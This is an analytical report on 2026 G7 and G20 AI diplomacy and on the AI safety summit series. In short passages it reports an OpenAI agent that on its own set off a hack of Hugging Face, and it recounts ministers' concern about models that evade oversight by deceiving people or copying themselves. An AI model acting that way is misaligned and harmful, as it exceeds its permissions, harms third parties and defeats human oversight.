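The companies also had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's best models had just become unavailable in every market, and any company that sells abroad would prefer one set of standards to several. The day before the lunch, Kirton argued that technology firms did not want to meet eight different sets of rules. Governments had reason to listen to the companies, which knew far more about the models than they did, but the lunch was partly about whether those companies could keep selling them.

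### An American-led coalition

Amodei and Hassabis used the lunch to propose a coalition, led by the United States, that would shape international rules and standards for AI. The meeting was closed, so Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, relies on two people who described it to CNBC anonymously. Amodei wanted the coalition to cover three subjects, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*:

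1. "structured access" to frontier models, which means deciding who may use them and on what terms;
2. a framework for trade in chips and other critical components that would leave out China;
3. joint responses to the risks of AI in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Altman made a narrower proposal for a formal international forum to set global testing standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a US-led forum for democracies. He said countries could secure continued access to frontier models by adopting its standards.

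Lehane's remark describes a bargain that was not in any earlier G7 text on AI. The Hiroshima code gives companies and governments little benefit for taking part and no penalty for staying out. Governments would have a strong reason to adopt safety standards if access to the best models depended on meeting them. But the country that controlled access could also use it as leverage in other matters, such as trade disputes, and would not face similar pressure to meet the standards itself.

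Constantin reported that Carney supported the idea of an American-led coalition. The meeting produced no binding commitments. Trump called it "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be careful with it", but he also boasted that the United States was ahead of China. On the same day Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries. China could hardly have accepted Amodei's plan, which was partly intended to keep chips out of China. A coalition on those terms could set common standards for most of the leading companies, but it would not cover Chinese developers.

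### "Trusted partners"

European governments wanted to regain access more urgently than they wanted a new organisation. A proposal emerged for a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreign countries or companies use the restricted American models. The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing diplomatic sources, reported that country representatives discussed it mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the opening dinner on 15 June.

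President Macron supported the idea and discussed ways of regaining access with Amodei before the lunch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued at the lunch that both sides would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models, because European and American financial systems are connected. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the formula as a compromise. Washington did not want to open its most advanced models to everyone, but it could not shut out its allies completely.

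There is a good security argument for the scheme. A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Milan face the same attackers as their American counterparts, and they can repair flaws in time only if they find them before the attackers do. Foreign governments could also test the models themselves instead of relying on the developer's reports. But each new partner increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse access, and Washington would have to trust foreign organisations to check their own staff.

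The scheme would also have left partners dependent on the US government, which would have chosen them and could have removed them. For Carney, who wanted unhindered access, this was worse than building Canadian and European models, though much faster.

No G7 text adopted the trusted-partner programme. Macron said after the summit that he expected progress on broader access within weeks, and Bitter still listed the programme among the reported initiatives in mid-July. But the pressure had eased by then because Anthropic's two models had returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The members do not appear to have published any criteria for choosing partners. Foreign users' access still depends, as it did before 12 June, on an American decision that Washington could reverse.

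### What the leaders adopted

There was no communiqué at Évian either. *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (Xinhua, 2026), citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, reports that the organisers dropped the idea during the preparations to avoid drawing attention to differences between the United States and its allies. The leaders instead adopted nine statements. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026) lists their subjects as geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. None is specifically about AI.

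Frontier models appear in one paragraph of the G7 statement on growth. It contains three requests:

1. Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" of AI, including in the financial sector, and consider its effects on productivity and labour markets. They should do so with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies.
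2. The G7 cyber expert group should "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in response to recent developments in frontier AI.
3. Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

The leaders set no deadline and did not ask for a report. Nor did they mention the American order, trusted partners or a coalition. Reuters, in a story published by techpartner.news as *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), described the first two requests as tasking officials "with assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. That is stronger than what the leaders wrote, because ministers can discuss a risk at one meeting but would need analysts, data and a conclusion to assess it.

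The choice of group also narrows the subject. The cyber expert group, which dates from 2015, consists of officials from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. It is well suited to preparing for an AI-assisted attack on banks and has run exercises of that kind before, but it has no reason to consider biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

Macron claimed more in his closing remarks, saying that the members were building "a platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies", which would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. He said this was "exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. He presented it as a continuation of GPAI, the partnership that Canada and France had begun. The leaders may well have had an oral understanding, since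 Lehane described something similar, but it was not among the nine agreements they put in writing.

| | Apulia, 2024 | Kananaskis, 2025 | Évian, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the leaders dealt with AI | Parts of one long communiqué | A separate statement | Parts of the statements on growth and on minors |
| Main subjects | Work, Africa, the Hiroshima code | Adoption by governments and small firms, energy | Financial and cyber risks, children's safety |
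| On the safety of advanced models | Monitor the code, link up AI safety institutes | AI should be "secure, responsible and trustworthy" | Discuss risks, share information on cyber threats |
| Tasks for ministers | Write an action plan on AI at work | Write an energy work plan, explore public investment | Discuss AI in finance, review progress on protecting minors |

### The line on impartial evaluations

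Bitter gives the impression that the leaders went much further at Évian. He writes that they "unanimously agreed" to share data and to have impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. If the agreement covered frontier models, it would be the most important AI commitment of the year, because someone other than the developer would have to test them.

Bitter's quotation comes from the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full. It omits the end of the sentence, which gives the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders wrote that scientific knowledge and evidence-based policy would benefit from the evaluations. They undertook to work with others "to support this research and evaluations", but stopped short of promising the evaluations themselves.

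The passage is still useful. To find out whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, researchers need data and access that companies rarely give. If governments secured that access for children's safety, they could later ask for the same access to study other risks. But testing how a chatbot talks to a 14-year-old is very different from testing whether a model can hack into a power station, and a company could agree to the first while refusing the second.

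### What France had planned

Children's online safety was France's own priority. Before the education ministers met on 19 May, France had already promised that the subject would "feature prominently" at Évian, according to the French Presidency of the G7's *A Safer Digital Space for Minors* (2026). Ten days later, the digital ministers agreed on common principles for protecting minors, which the leaders endorsed. The leaders' call covers age checks, parental controls, default settings for chatbots, and AI-generated sexual images of children. India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported it.

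Protecting children online was a good subject for a host that needed American consent. Most members were already writing laws on it, and a government that dislikes AI regulation can still support rules for children. France also had plans that suited its industry, including a shared vocabulary for degrees of openness in AI models. Mistral, the leading French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models.

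France had also planned some work on the risks of advanced AI. In their May declaration, the digital ministers acknowledged that criminals or hostile states could misuse AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, though they did not mention loss of control. They agreed to start discussing how to make AI risk assessment methods easier to compare. The discussions would involve the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies.

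Frontier risk was therefore already on the summit's agenda when the order of 12 June made access the urgent question. The growth statement's paragraph on frontier models reflects an older worry about what models like Mythos could do to banks, and the leaders could have written it without the order. The trusted-partner talks were the part of Évian that events forced on France, and nothing from them appears in the adopted texts. Negotiators had only five days between the order and the end of the summit, and they needed the consent of the government that had issued the order.

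### From Évian to the Paris Call

The finance ministers did more than the leaders had asked when they met in Bangkok on 15 October. They approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, in which officials talk through a simulated attack and decide who would do what. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, notes that the scenarios resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan the next day, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not set a date. If the exercises take place in 2027, they will fall under an American presidency, which may help because the US Treasury has long played a leading part in the cyber expert group.

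Macron's platform moved more slowly. On 22 September Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI, which does not need every member's agreement. The statement still included a high-level expert group only as an option, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

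On 9 November, Macron held a meeting outside the G7 with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories list the AI meeting at Évian, the Hiroshima process and a September session of the UN Security Council among the efforts that prepared the way.

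The Paris Call contains much more on frontier risk than any text from the three G7 summits. Its signatories agreed to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and "loss of control";
- publish the results of evaluations in a standard format, apart from sensitive findings;
- give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels;
- work on sharing information about serious incidents.

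Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down models "within their control", including models still in training or used only inside the company. This is close to the controllability principle that Takaichi proposed at Takamatsu ten years earlier, but this time companies themselves signed the commitment. The phrase "within their control" limits the promise, because a developer cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published. The signatories acknowledged that people can also strip the safeguards out of such a model, but they made no specific promise to prevent it.

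The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Germany and Italy did not sign either, but the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn, which had attended the lunch, signed. So did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not.

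Macron gave up consensus, so no country could block this text and he could include loss of control and shutdown. But he lost the support of the government with the most power over the leading developers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no real force, and Stanciuc pointed out that it has no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair, because a company that has signed can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to release.

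France made easier progress in the autumn on the subject it had planned. On 10 November the United Arab Emirates joined a French-led declaration on protecting children from harmful AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The leaders at Évian had asked ministers to assess progress on minors' safety by the end of 2026, and that assessment will show whether France finished the work during its presidency year.

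The work on standards may continue in the G20, a larger forum. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), the British government said after the Paris meeting that it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. Britain would take over from the United States, which spent 2026 persuading the G20 to write fewer new rules.

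## The United States, 2026: the Carolina Principles in the G20

The United States chaired the G20 in 2026, while France chaired the G7, and used the position to seek agreement on regulating new technology lightly. Ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies on 2 September. The principles are voluntary and milder than much of the press coverage suggested. Governments that support them can still regulate AI and create new agencies to do so. But the ministers did not name any danger of advanced AI in them, and they addressed none of the principles to the companies that build it.

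### A shorter agenda and an absent member

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and announced that it would return the group to its "core mission" of growth and prosperity. The announcement, quoted in the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026), lists three themes: "limiting regulatory burdens", affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. The presidency's four working groups covered these themes and trade. Cutting regulation was therefore a goal of the whole presidency nine months before ministers agreed on anything about technology.

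The Lowy Institute thinks a shorter agenda can be sensible, because a forum that takes on every global problem gives each one little attention. It found the strongest progress in energy, where ministers meeting in Houston agreed on four outcomes, including one on household access to energy. But Washington also wanted to remove subjects that earlier hosts had made central. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites two anonymous delegates who said that, at the sherpas' meeting in Washington at the end of June, the United States pressed to take poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender out of the draft leaders' declaration.

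South Africa was not there to object, because President Trump had announced in November 2025 that the United States would not invite it to any G20 meeting in 2026, repeating his accusation about the treatment of white Afrikaners. President Ramaphosa replied that South Africa was a founding member and would continue to participate fully. The G20 has no charter with a procedure for suspending a member, so the host could keep South Africa out by not inviting it. The United States did this alone, whereas the other G8 members had acted together when Russia lost its place in 2014. Euronews' *Trump lädt Putin zu G20 ein* (2026) reported that the United States also invited President Putin to the leaders' summit.

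The troika could not work without South Africa, the previous host. The Lowy Institute warns that dropping it makes the G20 more dependent on the preferences of whoever holds the chair. South Africa's absence directly affected the G20's work on AI, because it had run the 2025 AI task force and created the AI for Africa Initiative with the African Union. Only the African Union could defend the initiative in 2026, and the ministers did not mention it.

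### The meeting at Chapel Hill

The Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the Innovation Ministerial on 1 and 2 September. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House office, said in his opening speech that the G20's Innovation Working Group had finalised the principles within a few months, according to Gökkoyun (2026), *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*.

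Kratsios led the first day, on innovation policy, AI in public services and technical skills. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, led the second, when the trade ministers discussed intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. These six subjects became the "pillars" of the ministerial statement.

The hosts gave company executives a prominent role. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke by video. Lutnick interviewed Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, on stage, and his programme also included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic. Some of these companies had asked for international standards at Évian in June. The Star reported that at Chapel Hill, Musk, Huang and Altman supported the administration's call for a hands-off approach.

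The ministers adopted the statement, the Carolina Principles and the AI Prosperity Objectives. Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). His figure is correct only if it counts the European Union and the African Union as countries and leaves out South Africa. The ministers worded the three texts more carefully, calling themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill" in each, which does not imply that an absent member agreed.

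### From research to adoption

The G20 ministers' Carolina Principles contain 24 aims in three parts, which cover a technology's path from the laboratory to everyday use. The text refers to "emerging technologies" in general and never mentions artificial intelligence, following Kratsios's argument that governments should not treat each new technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem".

The part on discovery covers research. Governments aim to fund basic science in ways that attract private investment, reduce paperwork for grants and consult companies when they choose research priorities. One of the more original aims is to publish useful results from failed projects so that others can learn from them.

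The part on commercialisation is about getting inventions to market. Governments would pay for results where ordinary grants do not produce them, and would be the first customers for new products. They would also provide regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a company is exempt from some of the usual rules. The ministers recommended considering faster approval for pilot projects because "supervised environments carry lower risk".

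A trial of an advanced AI system can cause harm outside the trial, whereas a delivery drone's trial on a test field can fairly be assumed not to. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI agent acting on its own set off a hack of another AI company, Hugging Face. The ministers asked for "appropriate risk management" in sandboxes but did not explain what that would require.

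The part on adoption contains the aims on regulation, along with training, infrastructure, technical standards and voluntary cooperation between countries.

### The clauses on regulation

Three of the aims on adoption matter most for how governments regulate AI:

1. Governments apply the rules that already exist in each sector, "where appropriate", so that they can use the regulators' expertise and powers of enforcement.
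2. They focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and write new rules to fill gaps instead of duplicating protections.
3. They consider the "opportunity cost" of delaying or forgoing a technology, among other factors.

The first clause works well for AI that does one job. A medical regulator knows far more than a new AI agency would about whether software that reads X-rays is good enough for hospitals. The clause works less well for a general-purpose model, which may write code for a bank and also advise a chemist. Bank and chemical regulators can supervise how their sectors use the model, but neither is responsible for how the developer tests it or protects its weights. The ministers wrote the clause to govern the "use" of technologies, which leaves much of what frontier developers do outside it.

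The clause on gaps allows governments to address this problem. Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example of a technology that needed new rules, because existing aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone deliveries. By the same reasoning, a government could treat a model that evades human control, or one that helps someone make a biological weapon, as a novel consideration. The ministers neither suggested nor ruled out this reading.

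The clause on delay corrects a bias. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve an AI tool that detects cancer, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can name them, whereas the public hears about the victims of a product that a regulator approved too early. But the comparison changes when the possible harm is severe and permanent, because a government can approve a delayed model later but cannot take back one that thousands of people have copied. The ministers did not say how to weigh a certain, moderate loss from waiting against a small chance of a disaster.

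### Did the G20 agree not to create AI regulators?

The Star, using a Bloomberg report, wrote that the document calls on countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) gave the same impression. Neither the published principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a request.

Under the aims, governments should rely on existing legal frameworks where possible. Where those do not fit neatly, regulators should have "flexibility to determine the appropriate pathway". A country that set up an AI agency to handle risks no existing law covers would be acting within the principles. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, kept closer to the wording, reporting a preference for existing sector rules.

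The stronger claim describes what Washington had wanted. On the first day of the meeting, Reuters quoted a White House official as saying that the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI. The public record does not show whether other governments refused a clause against new organisations or whether the hosts never put one in the draft. According to Gökkoyun, Kratsios told the ministers that supporting the principles would not mean harmonising their legal systems or standardising their regulators.

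The American government had not ruled out a new regulator at home either. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that officials were still debating an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, and had completed but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. She also described a struggle for influence over AI policy between the two offices hosting the meeting, but a White House spokesperson denied this.

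### What earlier hosts left behind

The three texts keep some vocabulary from earlier presidencies, mostly outside the Carolina Principles. The table shows how often the ministers used five words and phrases.

| Word or phrase | Carolina Principles | Ministerial statement | AI Prosperity Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "G20 AI Principles" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Human-centric" | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "Data free flow with trust" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
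| "Safety" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Risk", including "risks" and "risk-based" | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In their statement, the G20 ministers "acknowledge" the AI principles that members adopted under Japan's presidency in 2019. The sentence introduces a passage in the public services pillar on using AI in hospitals, schools and transport. The ministers now apply "human-centric", a term G7 ministers used at Turin in 2017, to innovation and adoption. In 2019 the phrase "human-centred values" headed a principle on human rights and fairness.

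"Data free flow with trust", Japan's other contribution from 2019, also has a narrower meaning. At Osaka it covered data crossing borders in general, but at Chapel Hill the ministers applied it to voluntary sharing of supply chain information.

The Carolina Principles also draw, less obviously, on the substance of the 2019 advice to governments. All five of those recommendations, from investing in research to cooperating internationally, have counterparts there. The other part of the 2019 text, on what developers and users of AI should do, has no counterpart. The words "transparency" and "accountability" appear in the Carolina Principles, but they concern public research money and the clarity of regulation, not AI systems.

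In November 2025 the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge credited successive G20 hosts with building an alternative to technological nationalism, and asked whether it would survive the change in American policy. Much of the vocabulary survived, but the ministers now wanted their policies to "strengthen national competitiveness", a goal closer to rivalry than to the cooperation the earlier hosts had promoted.

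*The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) stay closest to the earlier hosts' concerns. The nine objectives deal with training, including apprenticeships, AI teaching in schools and industry-funded doctorates with access to powerful computers. Companies and universities can support them through a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact. The ministers affirmed the value of investing in connectivity, data, computing power and skills, nearly the same list that South Africa and the African Union drew up for AI for Africa, but they committed no money and set no targets. They also wanted "clear communication" about AI in the workplace, a weaker aim than in 2024, when leaders in Rio encouraged companies to consult their workers.

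### "Safety" and "risk"

The word "safety" does not appear in the Carolina Principles. It appears once in the ministerial statement, in a passage on using AI to compare "safety, performance, simulation, and testing data" between trading partners. That passage is about trade in goods, not the safety of AI itself. The ministers preferred "secure" and "trustworthy", in line with the Trump administration's earlier decision to drop "safety" from the name of the US institute that tests AI models.

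"Risk" is more common, but the ministers never describe a risk from AI. The Carolina Principles mention risk management in sandboxes, the lower risk of supervised trials, sector regulators' knowledge of risks, and a balance between "risk considerations and opportunities" in standards. In the statement, two of the word's four uses concern supply chains, and the other two are a general reference to "risk-based" approaches and a wish to protect people from risks.

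In the statement, ministers also recognised that competition alongside standards can help make AI trustworthy, and affirmed that consumers will determine which models best meet their needs. Consumers can judge whether a model is useful to them, but they lack the means, and have little reason, to find out whether it would help a stranger attack a hospital, since the victim would usually be someone else. The closest the ministers came to calling for tests of such dangers was encouraging members to "advance measurement science for AI".

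### Why the others could sign

The agreement required very little of the other members. Each part of the Carolina Principles begins "We aim to". The ministers said the principles should apply "in a flexible manner", given each member's laws and circumstances, and called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". All international cooperation under the principles is voluntary. A government could sign without changing its plans, whether it intended to pass a strict AI law or none at all.

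Sovereignty appealed to governments for different reasons. It protects the European Union's AI Act and China's controls on online content from the charge that they break a G20 agreement. It also suits the Trump administration, which wants no international body to oversee American companies.

European negotiators could also point to the principles' references to data protection and "fundamental freedoms". The EU can argue that its AI Act fills gaps in existing law, which the principles allow. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was still uneasy afterwards, telling Bloomberg that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely and that agreement among so many countries was "not easy". Canada had also planned to argue for "public trust and safety", and the word "trust" appears in the final principles.

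The hosts compromised in the passage on copyright. Lutnick had argued at the meeting for letting companies train AI on copyrighted works under "fair use", an American legal exception, according to *"卡罗来纳原则"藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), an article by a Fudan University researcher in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*. The ministers mentioned both such exceptions and "prior and express consent", the rule many authors and publishers would prefer, and left the choice to each member's legal process.

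Although China signed, its position at the meeting differed from the American one. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reported that Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, called for a global framework for governing AI with broad consensus and for standards written mainly through the United Nations. He also defended open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. His view of open-source AI was close to that of Zuckerberg, who had told the ministers that governments should not restrict it.

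Neither the United Nations nor open-source AI appears in the texts. But Jiang had asked for an "open, fair and non-discriminatory" system of standards, and the ministers recognised the value of standards that foster "open, fair, non-discriminatory, and transparent market competition". This is a common trade phrase, so it does not prove that China wrote the sentence, but Beijing could cite it in support of its position.

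China also had a diplomatic reason to cooperate, since President Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington a few weeks later. But in the same month it objected to passages on global risks and imbalances in the G20 finance ministers' text, which suggests that it accepted the Carolina Principles largely because they required nothing of it.

### The American case

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advises Trump from outside the government, gave the ministers the fullest defence of light regulation. IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) reports that he mainly opposed an agency that would approve AI models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. He said that new medicines can take years to get approved, while companies release new models every two months, and that models would wait in a long queue. He also doubted that the young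 founders of Google and Meta could have navigated such a process.

He added that AI is already subject to laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products and other harms, and that governments could regulate products once they were successful and their effects were clearer. He was open to more disclosure and audits. Huang told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm, and leave product safety to companies.

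This is a strong argument against licensing every AI product, but a weaker one against rules that cover only the most capable models. The few companies that can build those have far more money than students in a dormitory, and Sacks himself put this year's investment in AI infrastructure in the United States at about 800 billion dollars. Frequent releases also weaken the case for waiting. If a new model appears every two months, regulators who wait for its effects to become clear will usually be studying one that its developer has already replaced. Sacks's openness to audits could lead to a compromise, but the ministers included nothing on audits of AI models.

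Washington's own actions also undermine the case for responding only to proven harm. In June, before there was any public evidence of harm, it had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models over an unspecified security concern about what they could do.

### The critics' case

The Fudan researcher argues that the principles serve American companies because light regulation lowers their costs at home and opens foreign markets to what the White House calls the American AI technology stack. This is a package of chips, data centres, models and applications that the White House wants other countries to adopt. Developing countries would get cheap access at first but become dependent later, because they would be able to use AI without being able to build it. The researcher also notes that Washington wants fewer barriers to selling AI while restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

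A Chinese state newspaper has reason to publish this, since Chinese companies compete for the same markets. But others saw a similar motive. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the administration had become more anxious to keep other countries using American technology because Chinese open models had improved.

Stan (2026) argues in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a G20 sentence against new institutions could discourage governments from creating them. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but officials cite its language when they act at home. She wrote before the ministers finished, and the published texts do not contain the sentence she feared. Her point still applies to the clauses on existing rules and the cost of delay, which a company could quote against a proposed law. She also noted that the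 Financial Stability Board, a multilateral body, had just warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

TechRepublic doubted that existing agencies could cope with autonomous systems. This is the most serious objection to the principles as a guide for frontier AI, because they favor existing regulators, and that approach works only if those regulators are capable. The ministers' aims did include building capacity, but this was meant to support the development and adoption of technology. They did not commit governments to hiring people who could test an advanced model.

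### Before the Doral summit

The American hosts planned to ask the leaders to formally adopt the principles at their Doral summit on 14 and 15 December. At the start of that month, only ministers had agreed to them. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but no legal force.

The leaders were likely, but not certain, to keep the ministers' wording. Leaders had changed their ministers' language on AI before, as in Rio in 2024, when they dropped a demand that AI systems handling online content be "auditable". The declaration as a whole also depended on subjects more divisive than technology, including trade and Russia. Trump said in early December that he did not expect Putin to attend, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gipfel in Florida* (2026).

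Critics outside government still wanted something different. On 5 December, Athreya (2026), in *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance*, urged the G20 to regain control over unregulated AI, which she said was putting women in particular at risk. She argued that technology companies were setting the priorities of international meetings.

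## The AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026: the same hosting model applied to frontier risk

Britain did not chair the G7 or G20 in 2023 and was not due to chair either until 2027. When its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted governments to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, he invited them to a new summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. South Korea, France and India have since hosted later summits in the series. Like the G7 and G20, the series has a new host each time and no permanent secretariat. Unlike them, it has no fixed membership or rota, so governments volunteer to host.

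### Why Britain did not use the G7 or G20

Britain convened the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The G7 was already writing the Hiroshima code under Japan's presidency, but China is not a member. China belongs to the G20, but India held that presidency and had other priorities, and every member, including Russia, would have had to accept the text. Sunak also had a national motive. He had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

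The UK could choose its guests because it was hosting a new summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Fifteen of the G20's 19 countries attended, all but Russia, Argentina, Mexico and South Africa. The other 13 attendees included Kenya, Rwanda, Singapore and Ukraine.

China's invitation was controversial in London, and former prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to withdraw it. He replied that no serious AI strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers. China attended and joined the declaration, but Britain limited the work on testing to a smaller group. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and recognised the importance of working together on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not include China among the governments it lists.

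### Four hosts, four themes

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Safety | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Action | Impact |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | About 60 countries and organisations | 91 countries and organisations |
| Notable absences | None of those attending | China | United States, Britain | No leading AI power |
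| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Ministers named weapons and models that evade oversight | A reference back to Bletchley and Seoul | Nothing |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier models could do catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The governments promised to build a shared understanding of the risks and develop their own policies, but set no limits on what companies could build.

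Much of the rest of the declaration repeats, nearly word for word, what G20 leaders had adopted in New Delhi two months earlier. China, India and the United States had just accepted this language, so reusing it probably left more time for the new paragraphs on frontier AI.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together. Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024 and adopted the Seoul Declaration, signed by the same small group that had agreed on testing at Britain's summit. The next day, a larger group of ministers signed a statement that went further on severe risk than any other text in the series. It described models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also agreed to work on thresholds beyond which such risks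 would be severe, and to bring proposals to the next summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement or publicly explain why.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to public-interest AI, work, culture and energy use. The signatories of its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including China and India, commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not take up the thresholds. Britain and the United States, the two governments that had done most to launch the work on frontier risk, refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while US Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called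 the summit a missed opportunity.

India's AI Impact Summit was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, and two more countries joined later. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. South Africa, Argentina and Türkiye are the G20 countries missing from the list.

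The New Delhi declaration covers seven subjects, including access to computing power, skills, science and energy. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks of frontier AI. In New Delhi, they wrote that it remained important to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects", and they recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". India's choice of theme was unsurprising, since it had also put access to technology first as G20 host in 2023. The stress on voluntary measures and national sovereignty also made the text easy for the United States to endorse, a year after it declined to endorse the Paris declaration.

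### The International AI Safety Report

Britain wanted the summits to produce evidence as well as declarations. It asked Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier co-chaired a GPAI working group, to lead a "State of the Science" report. His team published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full edition, titled the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Between the two editions, the team released two short updates because the evidence was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

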